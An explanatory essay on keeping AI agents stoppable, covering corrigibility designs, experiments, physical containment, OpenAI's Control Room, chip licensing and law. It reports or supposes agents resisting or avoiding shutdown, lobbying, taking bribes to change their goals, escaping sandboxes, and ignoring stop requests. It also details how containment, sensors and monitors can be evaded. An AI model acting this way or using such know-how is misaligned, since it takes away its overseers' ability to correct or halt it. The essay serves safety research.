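The agent may also try to get stopped when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, making the expected score without a press 10. The agent would get the same amount as compensation when the arm pressed the button, so it values building the arm at 10, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads. A warehouse agent could similarly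 arrange for somebody to stop it whenever a large order falls through.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expected score might fix the coin problem. They are less hopeful about fixing the forklift problem, because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent.

### A car factory that doesn't lobby

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, traces part of the forklift problem to the earlier model's placement of the agent's goals outside the world. Nothing could damage them there, so the agent had no reason to protect them. Holtman puts the goals inside the world, as data that something could alter. This gives the agent a reason to protect them, including the stop rule, which determines what it does after somebody presses the button. Omohundro and Bostrom saw an agent's tendency to guard its goals as a danger, but here it helps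 preserve that rule.

Holtman tested the design on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars at each step. The agent values a petrol car at 2 and an electric car at 1. The public gradually turns against petrol cars and, after the sixth step, presses a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can delay the button press by building nine cars instead of ten and using the spare resources for lobbying.

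Without compensation, the agent lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect, and if it has enough influence, the public never presses the button. With compensation, it builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric ones, however much influence it has. The agent calculates the compensation when the public presses the button. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, if ten steps remain, petrol cars would have given it a total reward of 200 and electric cars will give it 100, so it gets an extra 100.

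The compensated agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it behaves strangely. It will spend the sixth step improving the petrol assembly line even though it knows it will never use the improvement. It also won't give up a single car to save the equipment needed to build electric ones.

Holtman therefore adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it will need after the button press. The agent receives a penalty of 10,000 if it can no longer do a minimally good job under the new goals. With this penalty, it protects the electric equipment. When it builds a second assembly line, it chooses a controller that obeys stop signals over an equally expensive one that doesn't.

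However, this fails for a line that makes only petrol engines, because the new goals penalise only finished cars. For such cases, Holtman assumes that agents will usually want to keep control of the machines they build, in case they need them for something else later. That is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't prove it.

The design must also penalise the agent for tampering with the button. Without a penalty, the agent is indifferent to disabling the button unless doing so increases production, in which case it will disable it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) lists the possibility of an agent taking a stop button apart for spare parts. Engineers would have to ensure that the agent loses more by doing this than it gains from the parts.

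An outsider could also bribe the agent. In one simulation, a visitor offers it free petrol cars if it deletes its compensation rule. It refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its own goals raises the bribe needed to just over 5,000 cars. But too high a penalty could lead the agent to build defences around the rule that makes it easy to stop. Holtman warns that it will divert a lot of resources to protecting its goals from very unlikely dangers, such as giant meteorites.

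### Giving the agent a reason to ask

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give the agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the person decide.

Suppose the warehouse agent wants to move all deliveries to the night shift. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that this is worth +10 to the owner and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent first asks an owner who always knows whether the plan is good, the owner approves it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Leaving the owner able to stop the agent is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once.

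This works because the owner's decision is evidence about whether the plan is good. Lightning might also switch the agent off, but it is no more likely to strike when the plan is bad, so the agent has good reason to fit a lightning rod.

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e. Asking is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. The more confident the agent is in its plan, the lower e must be for asking to be the better choice.

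| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Asking is better if the owner errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

If a good plan would do as much good as a bad one would do harm, the agent should ask only if the owner's chance of being wrong is lower than the plan's chance of being bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to other beliefs and other kinds of human error, and similarly concludes that the agent's choice depends essentially on how much it trusts its own judgement and the person's.

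Sometimes the agent would be right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the result also means that an agent has less incentive to accept a shutdown as it becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

The philosopher Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a small chance of error can remove an agent's incentive to ask its owner first. In one example, a personal assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she really wants. But Alice might be lying or fooling herself, or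 Rob might mishear her. If the chance of such an error is more than about 1.2%, Rob should book without asking.

Rob could still listen to Alice before deciding, but with a 2% chance of a misleading answer, he would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth also objects that some agents might not want to learn. The proof assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating also takes so much computation that real agents will at best approximate it.

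The misleading answers seem to me the more serious problem, because they affect even an agent that reasons perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a design that stays safe when engineers can't write down exactly what people want. Neth points out that the engineers must instead give the agent sensible starting beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. An agent with bad starting beliefs will conclude that the people trying to stop it are confused.

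Soares and colleagues had raised a related problem. Suppose an agent aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure how. It would accept evidence about whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because its designers left it uncertain only about the method.

An agent may have a reason to resist even when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the assistant knows which version of the operating system the code is for, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. Because each lacks information the other has, both can be better off if the assistant sometimes doesn't let the user decide.

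### Learning nothing from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without understanding what an off switch is. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind worked with Armstrong on preventing this, which they called making an agent "safely interruptible".

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.6 a day for sorting parcels indoors, or 1 for fetching parcels from the yard. It rains on half of all days, and if the robot is in the yard when it rains, somebody stops it and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore averages 0.5 a day. Because of the interruptions, the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days, when its owner wants it in the yard.

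Whether this happens depends on how the robot estimates the value of going outside. One common method, Sarsa, uses the move the robot actually made next. On rainy days that is the forced return, so the estimate falls to 0.5. Another method, Q-learning, uses the best move the robot could have made next, which is to pick up a parcel, so the estimate stays at 1 and the robot keeps going outside. Designers can repair Sarsa by making it use the move the robot would have chosen without the intervention.

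People can interrupt the robot only so often, because if they stop it every time it goes into the yard, it will never learn what the yard is worth. They can interrupt it more often later, as long as it still gets enough chances to explore.

A drawback of this approach is that the robot learns nothing useful from an interruption. If the owner stops it for driving too close to a child, it will go back to the same place the next day, because it treats being stopped as an outside event that has nothing to do with its plan. In the off-switch game, however, the robot treats an interruption as evidence that its plan was bad. A developer who used both ideas would need some other way, such as a lower reward, to teach the robot what it did wrong.

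A recent simulation also suggests that what an overseer does after stepping in can affect whether an agent resists. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a simple "child" agent and a "mother" who oversees it. The child can switch her off, after which nobody interrupts its reward. When the mother only stopped the child, it frequently switched her off in all five training runs of each version. When she corrected it instead, the probability that it switched her off rounded to zero.

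Even so, the child in the training world did better by switching the mother off if the reward for caring for her was less than about 82% of its own reward. A designer would therefore have to increase the reward for caring whenever the agent's own work became more rewarding.

Safe interruptibility is also of limited use for agents that can plan. A language model's training text describes shutdowns, so the model can infer that one would end its task even if it has never been shut down.

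### No preference about how long it runs

Exact indifference to shutdown is fragile. If the warehouse agent is indifferent between stopping today and stopping in a month, one extra parcel at the end of the month would make it prefer stopping in a month. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, looks for a lack of preference that no number of extra parcels could change.

A trajectory is one possible "life" of the agent, from when it starts until somebody shuts it down. Thornley, who also worked on ShutdownMod, proposes training agents to satisfy two conditions:

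1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Preference here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

People have similar gaps in their preferences, though these may sound incoherent. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Most people would stop choosing at random if one option improved enough, but Thornley's agent would not, however large the improvement. It would choose at random between a short trajectory with one delivery and a long one with a million.

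That seems to imply that the agent would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that real choices hardly ever determine how long the agent will run. Somebody might still stop an agent that locks every door, and a shutdown might fail even if the agent cooperates. The agent therefore chooses between gambles in which the possible running times are the same but their probabilities differ.

Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. It can allow a shutdown, or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

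| | If it stops after one step | If it stops after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. At each length, resisting leaves it one paperclip worse off. Resisting only makes the longer life more likely, and the agent doesn't prefer a longer life to a shorter one, so it allows the shutdown.

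The argument assumes that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change the odds between them. Thornley compares this to an ice cream shop that picks your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you don't care which flavour you get, you won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

Some philosophers expect an agent whose preferences have gaps to fill them in, because otherwise it might make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley replies that the agent could avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

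The design doesn't require the agent to care about people, so it could still help if training gave the agent the wrong objective. But resisting must leave the agent at least slightly worse off by its own objective. Changing a permissions file may set it back very little, but any loss is enough to deter it.

Barriers that bring some other benefit are harder to rule out. Suppose the warehouse agent fits locks to keep out thieves, and giving the site manager a key would take ten minutes. However long the agent runs, it gets slightly more done if it skips this step, so the manager is locked out even though the agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown. Thornley aims only to stop agents from resisting shutdown, and doesn't claim that they would maintain safety measures or pass them on to agents they build.

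### What the experiments have shown

To train such an agent, developers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and prevent it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. Without knowing its earlier choices, the agent can't alternate between short and long trajectories, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents this way on small grids. The agents collected coins and could press a button to get extra time. The researchers measured how evenly each agent spread its choices over the possible lengths of time, and how many coins it collected as a share of those available in the time it had. The agents came close to the best possible result on both measures. *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice* extends the experiments to language models.

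This is encouraging evidence that developers can train the random choice, but weaker evidence that a capable agent in the middle of a real job would refuse to give anything up to keep running longer, which is the behaviour overseers need.

Thorstad's main concern is how much value this design can lose. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press the button and collect 100 in a longer one. An agent that picks each game half the time averages 50.5 coins, while one that always presses the button gets 100. Yet the first agent gets a perfect score for usefulness, because it collects every coin it can in whatever time it has. The loss grows without limit as the longer game becomes more valuable.

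Thorstad compares this agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that the reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes, whereas this agent has no preference about how long it runs.

Both have a point, because the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, but its owner may well care how long it runs. If training taught the warehouse agent to treat a power failure like any other shutdown, it might not spend anything on a backup battery. The owner could buy the battery instead, a fairly small expense that is justified only if the agent would be dangerous without this training.

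*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines gaps in preferences with the off-switch game, in which a robot that is unsure what a person wants can block its own shutdown, cause it, or defer to the person. One requirement is that the robot's preferences about which task gets done and its preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other.

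### Asking language models to accept correction

Thorstad suggests that an agent could be more like his dog, which would rather eat the revolting thing it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is new evidence that carrying on might be harmful. If the agent cares about what people want, carrying on after being asked to stop is also worse than carrying on when nobody has asked.

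Developers of large language models mostly aim for something like this. They write down principles for how a model should behave, have people or other models judge its answers by those principles, and train it to give answers that are rated highly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to avoid being corrected or shut down. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models not to adopt aims of their own such as self-preservation or evading shutdown.

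Such principles allow a model to protest but not to lock anyone out, so they would rule out what Claude Opus 4 did in tests when it thought its users were committing fraud. They also leave a lot to the model's judgement, since it has to decide which oversight is legitimate.

It is hard to say how much this training achieves. The models in ShutdownMod responded differently to the same requests, but Biyani and colleagues compared finished products from different companies, not one model before and after it was trained to accept correction. The models may also have responded differently because they differ in general ability or in how they handle suspicious messages.

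When the models had no way to check who had sent the request to stop, they failed to stop in 502 of 4,200 tests. In 77% of those failures, the model carried on with the task without refusing or asking for more time. A principle about how to object won't help much in those cases, because the model doesn't object. Developers may need to train models to treat a request to stop as something they have to respond to before doing anything else.

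The wording of the request mattered too. In tests on recorded conversations with developers, Qwen failed to stop 18.2% of the time when the request was a plain "Stop now, please" followed by an instruction not to continue. That was about three times its overall failure rate on those conversations. A model can therefore accept most kinds of correction but do badly on a simple request to stop.

Krakovna and Kramar's result suggests that this training might not carry over to situations that developers didn't anticipate, but it assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible for current models. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one before. Models also learn general ideas, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

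That is a good reason to expect some carry-over, though Qwen's very different responses to different wordings show that it can be inconsistent. Thornley is more pessimistic about training models to dislike resisting shutdown, partly because resistance is complicated to define. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work isn't. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour, and even if they reward the right behaviour, the model might learn the wrong lesson. They also have no reliable way to check what it has learned, and a capable model might start working against them before training is over.

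Thornley therefore presents his proposal as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to make a model do what people want and to make it averse to resisting. Thorstad would rather give models plenty of experience with shutdown requests and catastrophic risks during training. The two approaches are compatible, and developers could test Thorstad's directly by training a model on shutdown requests in some kinds of work, such as programming, and then trying to stop it during other kinds.

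## How can the means of stopping an agent be kept out of its reach?

An agent with a reason to resist being stopped still needs an opportunity. Engineers can put its hardware and off switch out of its reach even if they think they have removed its motive, just as a bank locks its vault even if it trusts its staff.

### A car factory with its computer in another building

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman sketches a physical layout for an agent that runs a car factory. The agent's compute core, the hardware that computes its decisions, is in a separate building some distance away. Long cables, mostly underground, connect it to the factory. The agent also controls mobile robots by radio, so it could drive one into the core's building and tamper with the core.

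The agent's reward depends on a count of finished cars, which reaches the core through a cable, so the agent might want to tamper with the count. It could dig up the cable and send a false count. Encrypting the signal prevents that, but the agent could still attack the sensor at one end of the cable or the core at the other. The table shows how the layout protects the core.

| Part of the design | What it stops | What could still go wrong |
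|---|---|---|
| Separate building | Robots reaching the core during ordinary work | The agent sends a robot there on purpose |
| Five metres of mostly empty space around the core | Anything getting close without standing out | Something crosses the space before anyone can react |
| Breach sensors on the surface of the core | An intruder going unnoticed | The agent finds a way to fool the sensors |
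| Alarm to human responders | A break-in continuing for long | The responders arrive too late |
| Penalty in the agent's reward for any breach | The agent gaining by entering | The agent wrongly expects to avoid the penalty |
| Input terminal even further away | Overseers having to approach the core to change the agent's goals or switch it off | Somebody damages the terminal or its cable |

People build the perimeter to guard against the agent, and they control who gets in, though from the road the site might look like one that an agent had fortified. The measures also protect the core from outside attackers.

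The penalty should cancel the largest reward an agent could get by breaking in. Suppose honest car production is worth 1,000 to the agent over the next few months. Holtman caps the reward at twice the production that the designers expect, so a false count could bring at most 2,000, and the penalty should also be 2,000. An agent that breaks in and triggers the penalty ends up with nothing, so breaking in is worthwhile only if the agent sees a better than even chance of avoiding the penalty. Without the cap, a false count could be worth a million, and a 1% chance of avoiding the penalty would be enough.

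Too large a penalty would lead the agent to neglect its work and concentrate on defence, as with the penalty for changing its own goals. Holtman warns that this could endanger people who never intended to attack the core. Even a moderate penalty could have this effect on a small scale, because any new object within five metres triggers it, presumably including an engineer. Unless the designers make an exception for authorised visits, the agent has a reason to keep engineers out.

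Holtman also suggests a decoy. The designers put a button inside the factory, surround it with the same sensors, and promise the agent a high reward for pressing it without setting them off. Pressing the button also shuts the agent down. An agent that had learned to fool the sensors would do best to press this button first, which would reveal the weakness before the agent reached the core.

### Why five metres can't be perfectly safe

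Holtman says that absolute security is impossible against the most motivated attackers. Designers can get closer to it by adding radar, ultrasound, stronger walls or a larger empty zone. Because these measures can't guarantee security, he also tries to limit how much the agent could gain from an attack.

The penalty deters an agent only if it expects to receive it. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot before sending it into the core's building. The agent has never seen sensor readings for a spotted robot, and wrongly predicts that each moment inside carries only a 0.027% chance of triggering the penalty. The robot goes in and damages the core, whose faulty commands later make the factory explode. Holtman thinks this particular mistake is unlikely, and engineers could use simulations to estimate how often a learning system makes similar ones. The agent might also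 change some factory equipment without foreseeing that this will cause an explosion. That risk would be harder to estimate, and a perimeter around the core would do nothing to prevent such an explosion.

Choosing five metres is therefore partly a matter of judgement. Holtman compares it to building a bridge, where engineers might require the steel to bear three times the load they calculate. Their profession has rules about acceptable margins and revises them after disasters. Designers of advanced agents have much less experience to rely on. The comparison also understates the difficulty a little, because a capable agent might actively search for weaknesses in its safeguards.

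### What makes a stop button independent?

A perimeter protects the hardware, but overseers also need a reliable way to stop the agent. Ordinary security and safety engineering suggest four principles.

An agent must not administer its own permissions. Suppose the warehouse agent needs staff records to plan next week's shifts. The owner can give it permission to read them until Friday, using an account that the agent can't use or change. If the agent could grant this permission itself, it could probably also suspend the site manager's account. The rule must also prevent the agent from creating new accounts or editing the program that checks them, since either ability would give it control of its own permissions in practice.

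The means of stopping an agent, including the way people find out that something is wrong, must not depend on systems that the agent controls. If the site manager has a stop button with its own wire but learns about problems only from a dashboard that the agent maintains, the manager may never have a reason to press the button. A camera at the loading bay that the agent doesn't control would help more than a second button.

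More than one person must be able to stop the agent. Suppose the owner gives three people this authority, and each is reachable within ten minutes 70% of the time. If any one of them can act alone, there is about a 3% chance that nobody can stop the agent in time. If two have to agree, the chance rises to about 22%. These figures assume that each person's availability is independent of the others', which won't be true if they all attend the same conference. A sensible compromise is to let any one of them stop the agent but require two to restart it, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

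People must also rehearse stopping the agent. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes an OpenAI agent that got online on 20 September 2026. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and somebody eventually had to stop the agent by hand. A realistic drill might have revealed the fault earlier.

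How often to drill a stop system depends on how often it develops hidden faults. Suppose one appears every two years on average, and each drill finds any fault and leads to an immediate repair. With yearly drills, the system would be broken about 21% of the time without anyone knowing, compared with about 2% with monthly drills. If the switch works without the model's cooperation, it matters much less whether the model recognises a drill than it does in tests of whether the model obeys a request to stop.

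### Stop buttons on ordinary machines

Factory engineers have dealt with many of these problems for decades. European machinery law requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly, and that works in every operating mode. Once pressed, it must stay engaged until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The law treats an emergency stop as a backup to guards and other safety measures.

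An emergency stop doesn't always have to cut the machine's power at once. A heavy saw blade would keep spinning if the power were simply cut, so it may be safer to use the motor as a brake first. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows either method, as long as the motors aren't left powered afterwards.

Industrial robots also have a protective stop, which works automatically when, for example, somebody opens the gate in the fence around them. An engineer who programs a robot from inside the fence holds a three-position switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is held in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard in a panic.

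*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a similar pair of devices for advanced AI: an emergency stop button that people can press, and an interlock that automatically stops an agent before it improves itself at an explosive rate.

Much of this applies to agents. A stopped agent should stay stopped until a person restarts it, so data centre software that restarts crashed programs would need an exception. An agent may also need the equivalent of braking, such as a minute to save its logs and have its robots put down their loads, after which it loses power whatever it is doing. Holtman gives the compute core enough backup power to complete a safe shutdown. But some agents in ShutdownMod hurried to finish their work when ordered to stop, so an agent should be able to do only a few harmless things in its last minute.

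The machine rules are less helpful against an agent that tries to get round them, because they guard mainly against broken parts and human mistakes, not against a machine that can work out where its stop button is. Stopping a metal press also ends most of the danger, and the person at the button can usually see whether it has stopped, but the warehouse owner can't see whether a second copy of the agent is running in another country.

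### How OpenAI now stops its own models

The failed shutdown in September led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says the company looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. According to TechSpot, OpenAI will start a new training run instead of continuing with the model involved.

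This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In August, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks, after the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's current practice. OpenAI doesn't yet think it can prevent harm during research just by training models to behave as intended, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind three layers of protection:

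- a restricted environment that limits what the model can do
- a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath
- a network boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet

OpenAI keeps testing these layers by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is much better for testers to find such weaknesses than for a model to find them during training. But a new model may be more capable than all the testers, so a test that finds no way out can't guarantee that the new model will be contained.

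EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the July incident showed that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models, so OpenAI also monitors all research use of its most advanced models. If the monitoring detects that one has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out such stops. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

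1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job needs output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses and the model produces nothing more.

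This takes up to 35 seconds after the order to stop, because the software temporarily stores the results of its permission checks. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

Control Room follows two of the principles well. The check happens in the software that runs the models, so researchers don't have to remember to build a stop function into each experiment. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, that software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. Like the robot engineer's switch, this allows work to continue only while there is permission, so an agent that wanted to keep running would gain nothing by disabling Control Room.

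Agents can still do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work on a single maths problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 more actions after an order to stop. They would have taken nine million in the two and a half hours that the September shutdown took. Noticing a problem now probably takes longer than stopping it. The 18 minutes that could pass before a person acknowledged the September alert is about 30 times as long as the 35 seconds Control Room needs.

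Control Room also has a limited reach. It can block further output, but a program that an agent has already started elsewhere might keep running. A stolen copy of the model would run on other people's software, which wouldn't require Control Room's approval.

The models get closer to the systems that can stop them when they leave the research environment. Before a public release, OpenAI's staff use a new model for real work, with access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. A model that could alter the permission-checking software wouldn't need to break Control Room, so it matters a great deal who has to approve changes to that software.

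### Could the chips themselves refuse to run?

Some researchers propose building a shutdown function into AI chips. The function could stop an agent even on computers its developer doesn't control, for example after someone steals the model weights.

In the simplest design, a chip turns itself off when it receives an order with a valid digital signature. But an agent that controlled the site's network could block the order, and an uncooperative owner could unplug the network cable.

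An expiring licence avoids this problem. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and a key for checking signatures. A licensing body signs a licence that allows that chip to run for a week, for example, or to do a certain number of calculations. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down sharply. Each request for a new licence contains a fresh random number that the licence must repeat, so nobody can reuse an old licence. An agent can't forge a licence without the licensing body's secret key, and cutting off communication doesn't help it, because the chip then gets no new licence.

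The difficulty is choosing how long a licence should last. The table assumes that each chip renews its licence only when the old one expires, and that renewals happen at an even rate.

| Length of licence | Longest wait for a chip to stop after the licensing body refuses to renew | Chips that stop if the licensing body is out of action for a day |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 hour | All |
| One week | 7 days | About 14% |
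| 30 days | 30 days | About 3% |

A weekly licence is therefore of little use when people need to stop an agent within hours. It would be more useful against a site whose owner had resisted court orders for a month. Hourly licences would stop an agent sooner, but if one organisation issuing them failed for a day, hospitals and banks around the world could stop working.

Many of the components already exist. For example, chips can refuse to run basic software that their manufacturer hasn't signed, and phone makers can lock stolen phones remotely. The hard part is protecting the function from a chip's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory and spend years trying to make it skip the check. Designers would need to let outside experts attack a new chip for a long time before anyone could rely on it.

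Older chips would also stay in use. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, chips made before the change would provide at most an eighth of it after three years. But running an agent takes far less computing than training one, so an eighth could still be plenty.

A more serious objection is that other people could abuse the function. If chips obeyed orders to stop, somebody who stole the signing key could turn them all off. If chips instead needed licences to keep running, a thief with the key could keep any chip running, including a rogue agent's, but would have to disable the licensing body to turn chips off. A government that controlled the licences could also threaten to shut down another country's computers during a trade dispute.

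Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in a chip it sold there. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern is reasonable. Customers who fear a foreign off switch may also buy from another manufacturer, which would leave more chips without one.

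Several countries could share control of the licences. If any two of five countries could issue one, no single government could shut down the others' chips, because four would have to refuse. But any two of them could also keep a dangerous site running.

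## What do laws, company rules and international proposals require?

The rules in force mostly require developers to plan for a loss of control and report it if it happens. Duties to keep an AI system stoppable have been postponed or are still only proposed. The table shows where the main public instruments stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
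| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that make or use them | A way for people to halt the system safely | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | Assessing and reducing large-scale risks | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
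| White House Accord | Six US companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary, due by 31 December 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with high revenue from very large models | The ability to stop a model, and obedience to government orders to do so | Bill in a committee of the US House |
| Manchester Compact | Countries that join | Human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks | British plan for 2027 |

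### A stop button from 2027

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The current text of the human oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires whoever makes a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to override its decisions and to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

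Whether the warehouse agent needs such a button depends on what it does. It probably isn't high-risk if it only orders stock and books lorries, but it probably is if it also assigns tasks to workers according to how each of them behaves, because the Act lists that use as high-risk.

The duties were to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as this one, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The law might therefore never require the button on a warehouse agent that was installed in November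 2027 and whose design did not change significantly. The regulation also took machinery out of the group of products to which Article 14 applies directly, so machinery law still governs the emergency stop on a robot arm.

Article 14 doesn't explicitly require the stop to work without the agent's cooperation. A button that only sends a request to the agent's own software arguably doesn't provide effective oversight, but a manufacturer could claim that it does. The overdue standards would be a good place to settle this.

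### Europe's rules for the models themselves

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Most of the leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

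Developers that follow the code must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers must add safeguards until every risk is acceptable, or else hold the model back or withdraw it. They must also report serious incidents. For example, if a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, the first report is due within five days.

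The code therefore treats a model that resists shutdown as a risk to manage, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If the European Commission disagrees, *Article 93* of the Act allows it to request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power has applied since August 2026, because the postponement left the Act's general starting date unchanged.

 

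That is the nearest thing the EU has to an off switch for a model, but it is slow. The Commission may begin with a dialogue with the developer. The wording also fits a model on sale better than one still in training, and OpenAI's agents got out of control in July and September during testing and training, before any customer could use the models.

### What California requires, and what it nearly required

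California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Two kinds of critical incident are most relevant here. One is a loss of control that kills or injures somebody. The other is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent openly ignored an order to stop but hurt nobody, the incident would fit neither description. Yet regulators would learn a lot from such cases, because they could count them before anyone got hurt.

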